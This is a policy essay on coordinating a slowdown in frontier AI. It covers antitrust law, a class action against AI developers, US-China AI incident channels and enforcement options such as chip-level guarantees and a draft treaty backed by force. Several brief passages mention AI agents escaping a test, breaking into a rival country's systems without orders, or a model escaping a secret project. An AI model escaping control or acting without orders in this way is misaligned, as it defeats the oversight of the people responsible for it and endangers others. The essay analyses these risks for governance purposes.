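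Holland & Knight distinguishes between companies promising jointly to slow down and companies investing jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. The second arrangement is legally much safer, but it leaves each company free to speed up whenever it likes.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects companies from antitrust liability. It guarantees case-by-case review for genuine joint research ventures, and if the members notify the government, private plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. However, the act does not cover agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, unless the restriction protects secrets they have shared. A joint safety laboratory could qualify, but a promise by each company to slow its own research probably could not.

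Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. They must request the letter before carrying out the plan. A favourable letter would be reassuring, but the department can change its position, and the letter does not bind courts, state governments or private plaintiffs.

Antitrust experts quoted in The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* argue that existing law already allows companies to coordinate against catastrophic risks. Several pointed to an official statement that permits sharing information about cybersecurity. Miller, a lawyer at V&E, likewise thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption implies. They are probably right that a developer can warn its rivals how its agents escaped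 from a test. But a developer that tells rivals when it will train its next model, so that they can delay theirs, comes much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

### Buist v. Anthropic

The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's September essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their only claim is that the companies violated section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement.

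The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly than it would have under competition. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and a slowdown makes it worth only $18. Ten million subscribers would together lose $240 million a year, and triple damages would be $720 million. The plaintiffs concede in their complaint that the alleged agreement had not yet affected any products when they sued.

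According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports and have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also cite a July statement in which executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and they allege that company representatives had met regularly since then. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed in September that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks, and he saw no need for a waiver to do that.

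The complaint presents Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's unwillingness to wait for one as evidence of intent. Altman sounds less defiant in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, where he says OpenAI could begin "providing this confidence" without a waiver. That could refer to admitting evaluators rather than to a joint slowdown. If courts accept the plaintiffs' reading of the waiver request, they will discourage companies from asking for permission before they coordinate.

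The public evidence of an agreement to slow down looks thin. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that parallel behaviour alone does not support a claim of conspiracy. The replies to Amodei go beyond parallel behaviour, but Altman's specific promise concerned evaluators, and Musk expected research to continue at the same speed. METR's finding that Anthropic had accelerated also weakens the claim. The private meetings could matter more, because outsiders do not know what the companies discussed. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs may be able to demand records of those meetings.

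The plaintiffs accept that AI should slow down for safety, but object to competitors arranging this among themselves. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told CBS News that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. As of 3 October, when Levine last updated his account, no defendant had responded and the court had not certified a class. Responses were due in mid-October, and the court had scheduled its first case conference for 23 December.

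### The charge of protecting incumbents

Within days of the waiver request, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an antitrust exemption and new regulations, since the regulations would keep out challengers. Companies nevertheless approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A "moat" is whatever protects an established company from competitors.

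Distrust of the companies extends beyond the Trump administration. Ferguson's predecessor, Lina Khan, also rejects self-regulation, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The companies' commercial position gives critics reason to suspect their calls for a slowdown. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for one. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic would benefit from accepting a burden voluntarily and then having the state impose it on competitors. If audits cost every developer $50 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $50 billion in sales but 10% from a challenger with $500 million. The American Conservative's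 *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* warns that such rules could keep new companies from starting.

One kind of promise in Amodei's plan deserves more suspicion than the other. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) accepts embedded evaluators as a credible commitment because Anthropic bears their cost and gives up some secrecy. The plan's other steps would also bind competitors, so Anthropic's support for them is weaker evidence of good motives.

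Expensive audits would tend to protect incumbents, but a waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier would hurt the leading developer most. Anthropic's trial waiting period works this way. If a law did the same, a developer that was catching up could keep using its best model for research while the leader waited.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company cannot slow an industry by itself. Suppose the leader would finish a dangerous new model in January and its nearest rival would finish one in March. If the leader waits six weeks, the world gets six more weeks to prepare. If it waits six months, the world gets only two more months, because the rival finishes in March, and the leader spends the other four months behind. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so Anthropic cannot assume that others will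 wait.

A slowdown that excluded outsiders would fail for the same reason, since an outsider could overtake everyone who kept to it. Developers that want a safer pace and developers that want a cartel therefore both need rules for companies that never agreed to slow down. Ferguson is right that asking for an exemption and regulations together is a warning sign, but the request does not show which motive a company has. The content of the rules is better evidence, because rules that apply only to dangerous capabilities, and that established companies cannot write or waive for themselves, would be less useful to a cartel.

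Some objections remain even with a public regulator. The AI entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complains that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could stop it. He also thinks that companies with large legal teams would shape the rules aimed at them. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules under a waiver. That objection is stronger against a private agreement than against a law that legislators debate in public.

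### Four ways out

Years before Amodei's essays, Alaga and Schuett outlined several versions of coordinated pausing, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to pause. The options in 2026 cover a similar range.

| Way out | Is it lawful now? | What would hold a company to its promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent action | Yes | Its own interests and reputation |
| An antitrust exemption | Only if Congress grants one | Contract penalties, if the exemption covers them |
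| Talks supervised by the government | Yes, under an existing statute, if officials approve | Very little, because companies can withdraw |
| Regulation that binds every frontier developer | Only once legislators pass it | Fines and orders to stop |

The safest option legally is for a company to slow down independently, as Anthropic did with its delay, but the company can then reverse its decision without anyone else's agreement. Inviting rivals to follow can also create legal risk, because an antitrust regulator could read a pledge to slow down only if they do as an invitation to collude.

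The narrow waiver Amodei requested for "conversations" would let companies compare risks and discuss limits. It would not change the payoffs, so companies in a prisoner's dilemma would still have a reason to cheat on any limits they agreed to.

A broader antitrust exemption could let companies sign enforceable contracts with penalties, or deposit bonds with a third party. This could solve the commitment problem among the signatories if inspectors could detect cheating, but it would not bind a company that refused to sign. Of the possible solutions, it also most resembles a cartel. Regulators could not grant full immunity themselves, because customers and state governments could still sue.

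Companies would take a legal risk if they relied on informal government approval for a joint slowdown. In a 1940 price-fixing case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme and accepted it. The Supreme Court ruled that officials' tacit approval gave the companies no immunity.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president bring competitors together to make voluntary agreements for national defence, and it gives participants a legal defence against antitrust claims. Officials supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would do. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using it to restrain AI production would be unusual, because the law is meant to secure supplies. Supervised talks could produce common standards and a draft of future rules, but the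 agreements are voluntary and could not by themselves stop a company from leaving.

Regulation is the best solution among American companies, since a fine or an order to stop training reduces the incentive to race whether or not a company has agreed to slow down. Amodei wrote in September, in a passage quoted in The American Conservative, that regulation is the most effective method because it reaches companies unwilling to cooperate. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that restricts them all, even if a private agreement with the same terms would be illegal, so pursuing regulation jointly carries much less legal risk than signing a contract.

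The obstacle to a binding slowdown is political. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects the Democrats to have 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. A bill would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join, which Wiblin thinks is probably achievable. But Trump opposes pacing and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. Wiblin thinks that would be hard unless public concern grows or the bill becomes much weaker.

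Congress might still attach narrower measures to bills it must pass to keep the government running, and a large state could regulate developers without waiting for Congress. But neither can bind a developer in China, so American companies that accepted a legal limit would depend on their government to obtain a matching one from Beijing.

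## What the United States and China have agreed

As of 5 December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, warn each other of serious incidents and keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Neither had agreed to limit or slow its AI development, and there was no penalty for breaking any of the agreements they had made.

| Meeting | What the two sides promised | Could a rival notice a breach? | What would follow |
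|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing specific | There was nothing to breach | Nothing |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Hardly | Nothing specified |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | A missed meeting or unanswered call, yes; a concealed incident, only if someone traced it | Nothing specified |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By the American account, no major military operation without a human involved | Hardly | Nothing specified |

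### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as preparation for later talks, with no substantive agreements. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without another official dialogue.

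In November 2024, nine weeks before President Joe Biden left office, he and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their official accounts, so neither can easily deny having said it. But outsiders cannot see how a nuclear command reaches its decisions. The wording also leaves open how much the human must do, so a president who has a few minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is still formally in control.

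### The Washington agreement

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry statement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) observes that Washington advertised the summit's deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine, and that the two governments meant different things by "stability".

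Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng held the first round of AI talks in New York on 20 September. Afterwards Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit three days later.

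The White House published the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. Both announce a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The American text sets the next round "by November" and the Chinese text "in November".

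The two governments differ more over what to call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The name matters little, but the White House had announced an agreement that China would not confirm.

Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's remark at the White House that AI development should always be under human control. Xi's remark is compatible with new limits on AI but does not commit China to any.

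### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that the two of them would "do some joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when negotiators would draft them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Bessent was more specific in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said, more narrowly, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The broader version might require a person to approve every drone strike, while under the narrower one a general could approve a whole campaign and leave the strikes to machines. Centrum.cz's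 *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Trump administration has not explained which it means.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither version appears in any written statement released after the talks. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention military decisions.

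| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China respects the American wording |
| New limits on AI, September | China also wants to leave AI as it is | AI should always be under human control |
| Military AI, November | Humans must be involved in military decisions | No mention of the military |

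China may well have agreed in private to what Bessent described. But if its forces later let machines choose targets, its diplomats could truthfully say that China had never published a promise not to.

The two countries would be most tempted to break this promise in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. Waiting for human approval takes time, and each side may fear that the other has stopped waiting. An enemy would struggle to tell whether an officer or software had approved a missile battery's shot.

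It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* then gave the date of the next round as 27 November. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have confirmed that the meeting happened or said what it produced. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

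### What an incident channel can do

The channel would be most useful if AI agents from one country broke into the other's systems without orders. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the break-in was not a deliberate attack.

Suppose agents from one country shut down part of the other's power grid, and the victim thinks there is a 50% chance that the shutdown was deliberate. The victim would lose 15 units by failing to answer a deliberate attack and 10 by retaliating against an accident. Its expected loss is 7.5 if it holds back and 5 if it retaliates, so it retaliates. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of a deliberate attack was below 40%.

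Now suppose the first government calls and hands over the means to shut the agents down. An innocent government would do this 80% of the time, but a guilty one only 20%, because it would ruin its own attack. Handing them over lowers the chance that the attack was deliberate from 50% to 20%, and the victim holds back. A bare assurance that it was an accident would not have this effect.

If no call comes, the chance of a deliberate attack rises to 80%. A working channel therefore makes silence suspicious, which gives an innocent government another reason to call. The channel also makes a technical failure, or an official who is slow to pick up the phone, more dangerous.

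Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a system does not need strategic trust, only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable. He is right about accidents, since neither side gains from an unintended war. But a telephone line does not remove the incentive to defect from a slowdown, because in the prisoner's dilemma racing alone is still worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. A defector could also use the line to stall, by calling a secret training run a misunderstanding and promising to look into it.

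Governments also might not use the channel to report the worst accidents. If a model escaped from a secret project, the government responsible would have to reveal the project to report the escape, so it might first try to contain the model quietly and call only if that failed.

### What remains undefined

The two governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. A narrow definition could leave out the first signs of a serious problem, while a broad one could produce so many alerts that officials stopped taking them seriously, especially now that AI-assisted cyberattacks are common. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what kind of notice each side would give.

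The United States and China also have not said who will answer messages sent through the channel. Bessent negotiated it for the US Treasury, but the officials who would have to judge an attack on a power grid work mainly in intelligence, cyber defence and the armed forces. Companies would have most of the facts, and a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had disclosed it. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan lacks any role for the private sector.

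According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not explain what happens after an alert. A useful agreement might require a reply within hours, records of what the AI agents did, and an order to the company to stop them. Bessent told CNBC in September that OpenAI's management, not a group of agents, was responsible for the Hugging Face attack. If both governments applied that principle to their own companies, a victim would at least know whom to ask for a remedy.

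### The hotline that China suspended

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China responded by suspending its military hotline with the United States. The two countries did not agree to restore it until November 2023, and UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that they made limited use of it afterwards.

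In February 2023, during those fifteen months, an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. China said it was a civilian airship that had been blown off course, and the United States said it was spying. Hotlines are meant for incidents like this, but China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart that day.

In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was an accident. Lim and Kok recount that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts afterward.

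Given this record, an AI channel would probably fail in a crisis, when the two sides would need it most. China cut off contact in 2022 to show its anger, and it could do the same with an AI channel over Taiwan or chips. That cutoff lasted fifteen months, longer than the 12-month breakout time in the earlier example, so one country could gain a decisive lead in AI before the channel reopened.

Routine contact between specialists has a slightly better record. American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 under a maritime agreement meant to prevent accidents at sea and in the air. China suspended those meetings in August 2022 too, but they resumed in April 2024 and have been held twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The latest meeting went ahead in Shanghai in the week a new American chip rule took effect.

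In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing AI dialogue informed by this model. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in taking part. The advice is reasonable, but the maritime talks had all three features and still stopped for 20 months.

Automatic notices may be harder to interrupt than meetings. Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Washington and Beijing could exchange a short technical message every week, even with nothing to report. A missing message would be an early sign of trouble, and engineers would know whether the line worked.

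### What each side suspects

American officials suspect that China would let its companies cheat. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The firms, which include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, allegedly used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless".

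Even if the agencies are right, the firms broke no agreement between governments, because there was none. The accusation bears only on whether Beijing would restrain its companies when their misconduct helps China catch up. That matters for a slowdown, because companies do much of the work that governments would be promising to limit. But knowing about the misconduct would implicate Beijing much less than directing it, and a government may tolerate the copying of a rival's products without being willing to break an agreement it has signed.

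Chinese commentators suspect that safety talks are a way to contain their country. According to Asia Times (2026), many argued before the September talks that Washington wanted a dialogue only because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that it would tighten its controls anyway. The economist Cui Fan argued more mildly in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

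Cui describes American policy accurately, and American officials are fairly open about it. Bessent calls for cooperation on safety but also says that American developers must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Beijing is likely to judge proposals such as Amodei's by their effect on competition as well as on safety.

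Beijing has less reason to be suspicious of an incident channel. Zhao considers the most practical subjects for cooperation to be incident notices, uncontrollable agents and misuse by non-state groups. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group also told Lim and Kok that the two countries could work together on certain common interests, though he was not optimistic about the wider prospects.

### Should the AI talks be tied to trade?

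The AI dialogue is formally part of the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced in September that the first round had taken place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Yicai, *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). UDN reports that officials prepared the November round under the same mechanism.

Linking an AI agreement to a trade deal can make a difficult promise on AI credible. Suppose a country would gain 3 by breaking the AI agreement but lose cooperation on AI worth 2, and would gain 1 by breaking the trade deal but lose trade worth 4. If the two are separate, it breaks the AI agreement and keeps the trade deal. If breaking either ended both, it would lose 6 and gain at most 4, so it would keep both.

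Linkage mainly adds risk to an arrangement that both sides already want to keep. Suppose the incident channel is worth 2 to a country, which would gain only 0.5 by abandoning it. The country will keep the channel without linkage. But if a tariff dispute raises the gain from breaking the trade deal to 6, the country will break that deal, which is worth only 4. If the two are linked, the country gains 6.5 and loses 6 by abandoning both, so it will abandon the channel too. Something like this happened in 2022, when a quarrel over Taiwan ended talks about avoiding collisions at sea.

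Godek and Elmgren advise keeping the scope narrow, which favours separating AI talks from trade talks. The main argument against separation is that the trade talks involve senior officials who meet often and have things to offer each other. After Geneva, the specialists' dialogue lapsed for more than two years, and it revived only when Trump and Xi were meeting about trade anyway. American negotiators may also be unwilling to give up leverage. Experts quoted in Global Times expect Trump to keep using that leverage to serve his "America First" agenda.

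The incident channel should therefore be separate, with its own staff and a written promise to keep it open during other disputes. Trade benefits would be better reserved for a promise that one side might want to break, such as a limit on training, once inspectors could check compliance. The two governments currently have no such limit, and they are negotiating the channel alongside a trade truce that expires in January.

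## What can be done to a party that breaks the agreement

The United States and China have attached no penalty to any of their promises to each other about AI. For a penalty to deter cheating, its size multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain from cheating. If cheating is worth 10 and the other parties would detect it 40% of the time, the penalty must exceed 25, because 0.4 × 25 = 10.

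That calculation assumes that a cheat keeps its gain even when the others catch it. If they could also undo the gain, a cheat would gain only in the 60% of cases that nobody noticed. The average gain would then be 6, and any penalty above 15 would be enough to deter cheating. If the others could catch 80% of breaches and undo the gain, a penalty above 2.5 would be enough.

The calculation also assumes that the others punish every breach they find. If they punish only half, the penalty in the first example must exceed 50.

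### Will anyone carry out the threat?

Punishment comes after the harm is done and usually hurts the punisher too. If a government would lose more in trade by imposing sanctions than it would gain by making an example of the violator, it will let the breach pass. A potential violator can work this out in advance and ignore the threat.

Allies make the problem worse by leaving sanctions to one another. For example, each of five allies might lose 3 by imposing sanctions but give every ally, itself included, extra security worth 2. If all five act, each gains 7. But an ally that stays out while the other four act gains 8, so each would rather stay out, and the violator may face no sanctions.

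Even a single determined victim may prefer to forgive. In the earlier game between two developers, each gets 3 per year if both show restraint and 1 if both race. A developer might threaten to race forever if its rival cheats. But once the rival has cheated, both would do better to slow down again than to keep racing, so a rival that expects to be forgiven has little reason to fear the threat.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin analysed this problem in 1989. One solution is a punishment that the injured party wants to carry out. The cheat slows down for a year while the other developer races, which gives the cheat 0 and its victim 4. The victim has no reason to settle for 3 instead. The cheat has a reason to accept, because 0 this year and 3 next year is better than 1 in both years. It loses 3 from the punishment, which is more than the 1 it gained by cheating.

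Letting the victim of a violation race would be a poor remedy if racing endangers everyone. An AI agreement could instead require the violator to give the victim chips or money, which the victim would also be reluctant to waive.

### Release from obligations and loss of supplies

The mildest response to a breach is for the injured party to stop keeping its own side of the agreement. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to suspend or end the treaty. A threat to do this is easy to believe, since carrying it out frees the injured party from the burden of complying.

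Punishment can come too late. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, which Russia denied. The United States did not leave the treaty until 2019, and by then, it said, Russia had deployed the missile. Five years would be too long in an AI race where breakout takes 12 months. American officials also wanted to be free to match China's missiles, so leaving was not much of a sacrifice. A government that already wants to leave an agreement has a reason to exaggerate its rival's breaches.

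Releasing the other party from its obligations is also a crude response to small violations, because it can end an agreement that both sides still want. The parties could agree to proportionate release instead. If one exceeded a limit on training by 20%, for example, the other could do the same until the first complied again.

Cutting off chips or cloud services goes further because it slows a violator down as well as hurting it, but the delay may be short. Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips, expects 60,000 more to arrive steadily over the next year, and needs 120,000 chip-years of computing for a forbidden project. With the deliveries, it would finish in about 11 months. If its suppliers cut it off on the first day, it would finish in just over 14 months. If it had been renting half of its original chips abroad and lost those too, it would need 29 months.

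Cutting off a country's supply of advanced chips also requires several governments to act together, because the firms that make the chips and the machines for printing them are in different countries. Each government's firms would lose sales, and each government might hope that another would take the loss. The two leading powers would also be unequally exposed to this penalty, because China could not cut off America's chips in return.

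### Chips that enforce the rules

All of these punishments depend on someone deciding to act after a breach. Another approach is to build the rules into the chips, so that some breaches become very difficult. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains how this might work between rival states.

Each AI chip would come with a "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs. If someone tried to break into the enclosure, the device would disable itself. The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties could update the rules as the technology changed.

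Such hardware could make an agreement more stable by lengthening breakout time. In the earlier example, breakout took 6 months with AI-accelerated research, while detection and response took 8. If a violator first needed 8 months to defeat the enclosures or build chips without them, breakout would take 14 months. That would leave 6 months to spare after detection and response, provided inspectors could detect tampering as easily as forbidden training.

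The parties would have to decide who could change the rules. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring consent from every designated approver or from a large majority. They also consider updates that expire after a set time, and baseline rules that chips would fall back on.

Much depends on what happens when the two governments fail to agree. If the rules stay in force until both agree to change them, either government can block a new restriction meant to punish it. If chips stop working unless both governments renew a licence every three months, either can shut down the other's AI industry by refusing to sign. A permanent baseline reduces both dangers, because neither government could switch off the other's chips completely or escape the limits it had accepted at the start.

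Each side would also worry that the other had hidden a backdoor in the design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Rivals could review an existing design together or create a new one. If they trusted each other too little for that, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. This might raise the cost of the security features from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which Aarne and Petrie think would be tolerable.

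Inspectors would still have to check that factories followed the design. If they took apart one device in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one fake if there were 1,000 fakes, but less than a 10% chance if there were only 100. This would protect reasonably well against a secret training run, which would need many compromised chips, but poorly against theft, because a single compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model.

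Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial security features to fall short of what rival states would need, and think physical protection against tampering may require a new joint design. They believe the parties could introduce a basic version of the technology fairly quickly, but a highly reliable one would take longer. Chips already in use would need separate monitoring.

The hardware would not remove the need for punishment either. A state could still try to tamper with its chips or secretly manufacture unrestricted ones. Aarne and Petrie assume that the threat of retaliation would deter detectable attempts, but that requires someone to be willing to retaliate.

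### A draft treaty backed by force

In 2025, Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt superintelligence development until it is safe. The agreement allows measures up to military action against a party that breaks it. They expect that the halt might have to last for decades.

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. They would be the first members of its executive council, and a technical body would run the inspections. The main limits would apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

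| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The upper limit on training compute is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. Developers could keep running their existing models but could not train new ones at that scale.

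Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, to a declared and monitored site. A cluster of 16 would take about a week to reach the lower threshold for training compute and nearly two years to reach the upper one. Scher and colleagues point out that chips in a few known places are easier to monitor and, in a crisis, easier to destroy. A country that broke the agreement would therefore risk losing its data centres.

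A country that suspects another of a breach can first demand an explanation within five days. The council can then order an inspection, and the suspect must grant access within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

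However, the council acts only by consensus, so it could discipline other countries, but the United States and China, the two that matter most, could each block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself. The draft therefore lets any member take Protective Actions without the council's permission if it has credible evidence of a serious violation. The council would review the action afterwards. Members must try sanctions and other peaceful measures first, except in emergencies.

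A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large computing clusters, and it would remain a legitimate target if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms are much stricter than those of the nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left without penalty.

Scher and colleagues argue that openly describing the use of force makes the threat clearer and lets the agreement restrict that force. Members could not use a Protective Action to seize territory or change a government, and they would have to say publicly what would end it. Members would also promise not to retaliate against a Protective Action that met these conditions.

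The promise not to retaliate is itself a commitment problem. A government whose data centres have just been bombed will want to hit back, even if it has signed a promise not to. A state considering such a strike would know this and might hesitate, so a potential violator could doubt the threat. Force is more credible against a weak country than between nuclear powers, but the draft depends on it being credible in both cases.

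The draft also leaves violators with a short breakout time, because the chips would still exist. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose not to require this because existing AI models are useful, and they hope that strong verification will make up for the shorter warning time.

Better algorithms would also weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to drop below one chip within three years to give the same protection. The draft therefore also bans research that would make AI more capable.

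Scher and colleagues' draft agreement restricts training far more than use, so they warned that an agreement would need more intrusive controls once existing models could do much of the work of AI research. That warning is more pressing now that METR estimates that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

In a conference version of their proposal, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would sacrifice useful AI capabilities and America's lead, and could give authoritarian governments new tools. They also acknowledge that leaders might one day fear a secret project so much that they consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The treaty would therefore hold only while its members believed that enforcement was working.

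### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of force can restrain rivals without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI before it succeeds.

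Mutual assured destruction is the idea that nuclear powers do not attack one another because the victim could strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nuclear first strike as worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it does not, and I is the cost of the attempt. With I = 1 and π = 0.5, the prize must exceed 102 if D is 100, but only 7 if D is 5. In the paper's AI race, the threat of retaliation restrains neither side, because the winner dominates so completely that the loser can never strike back.

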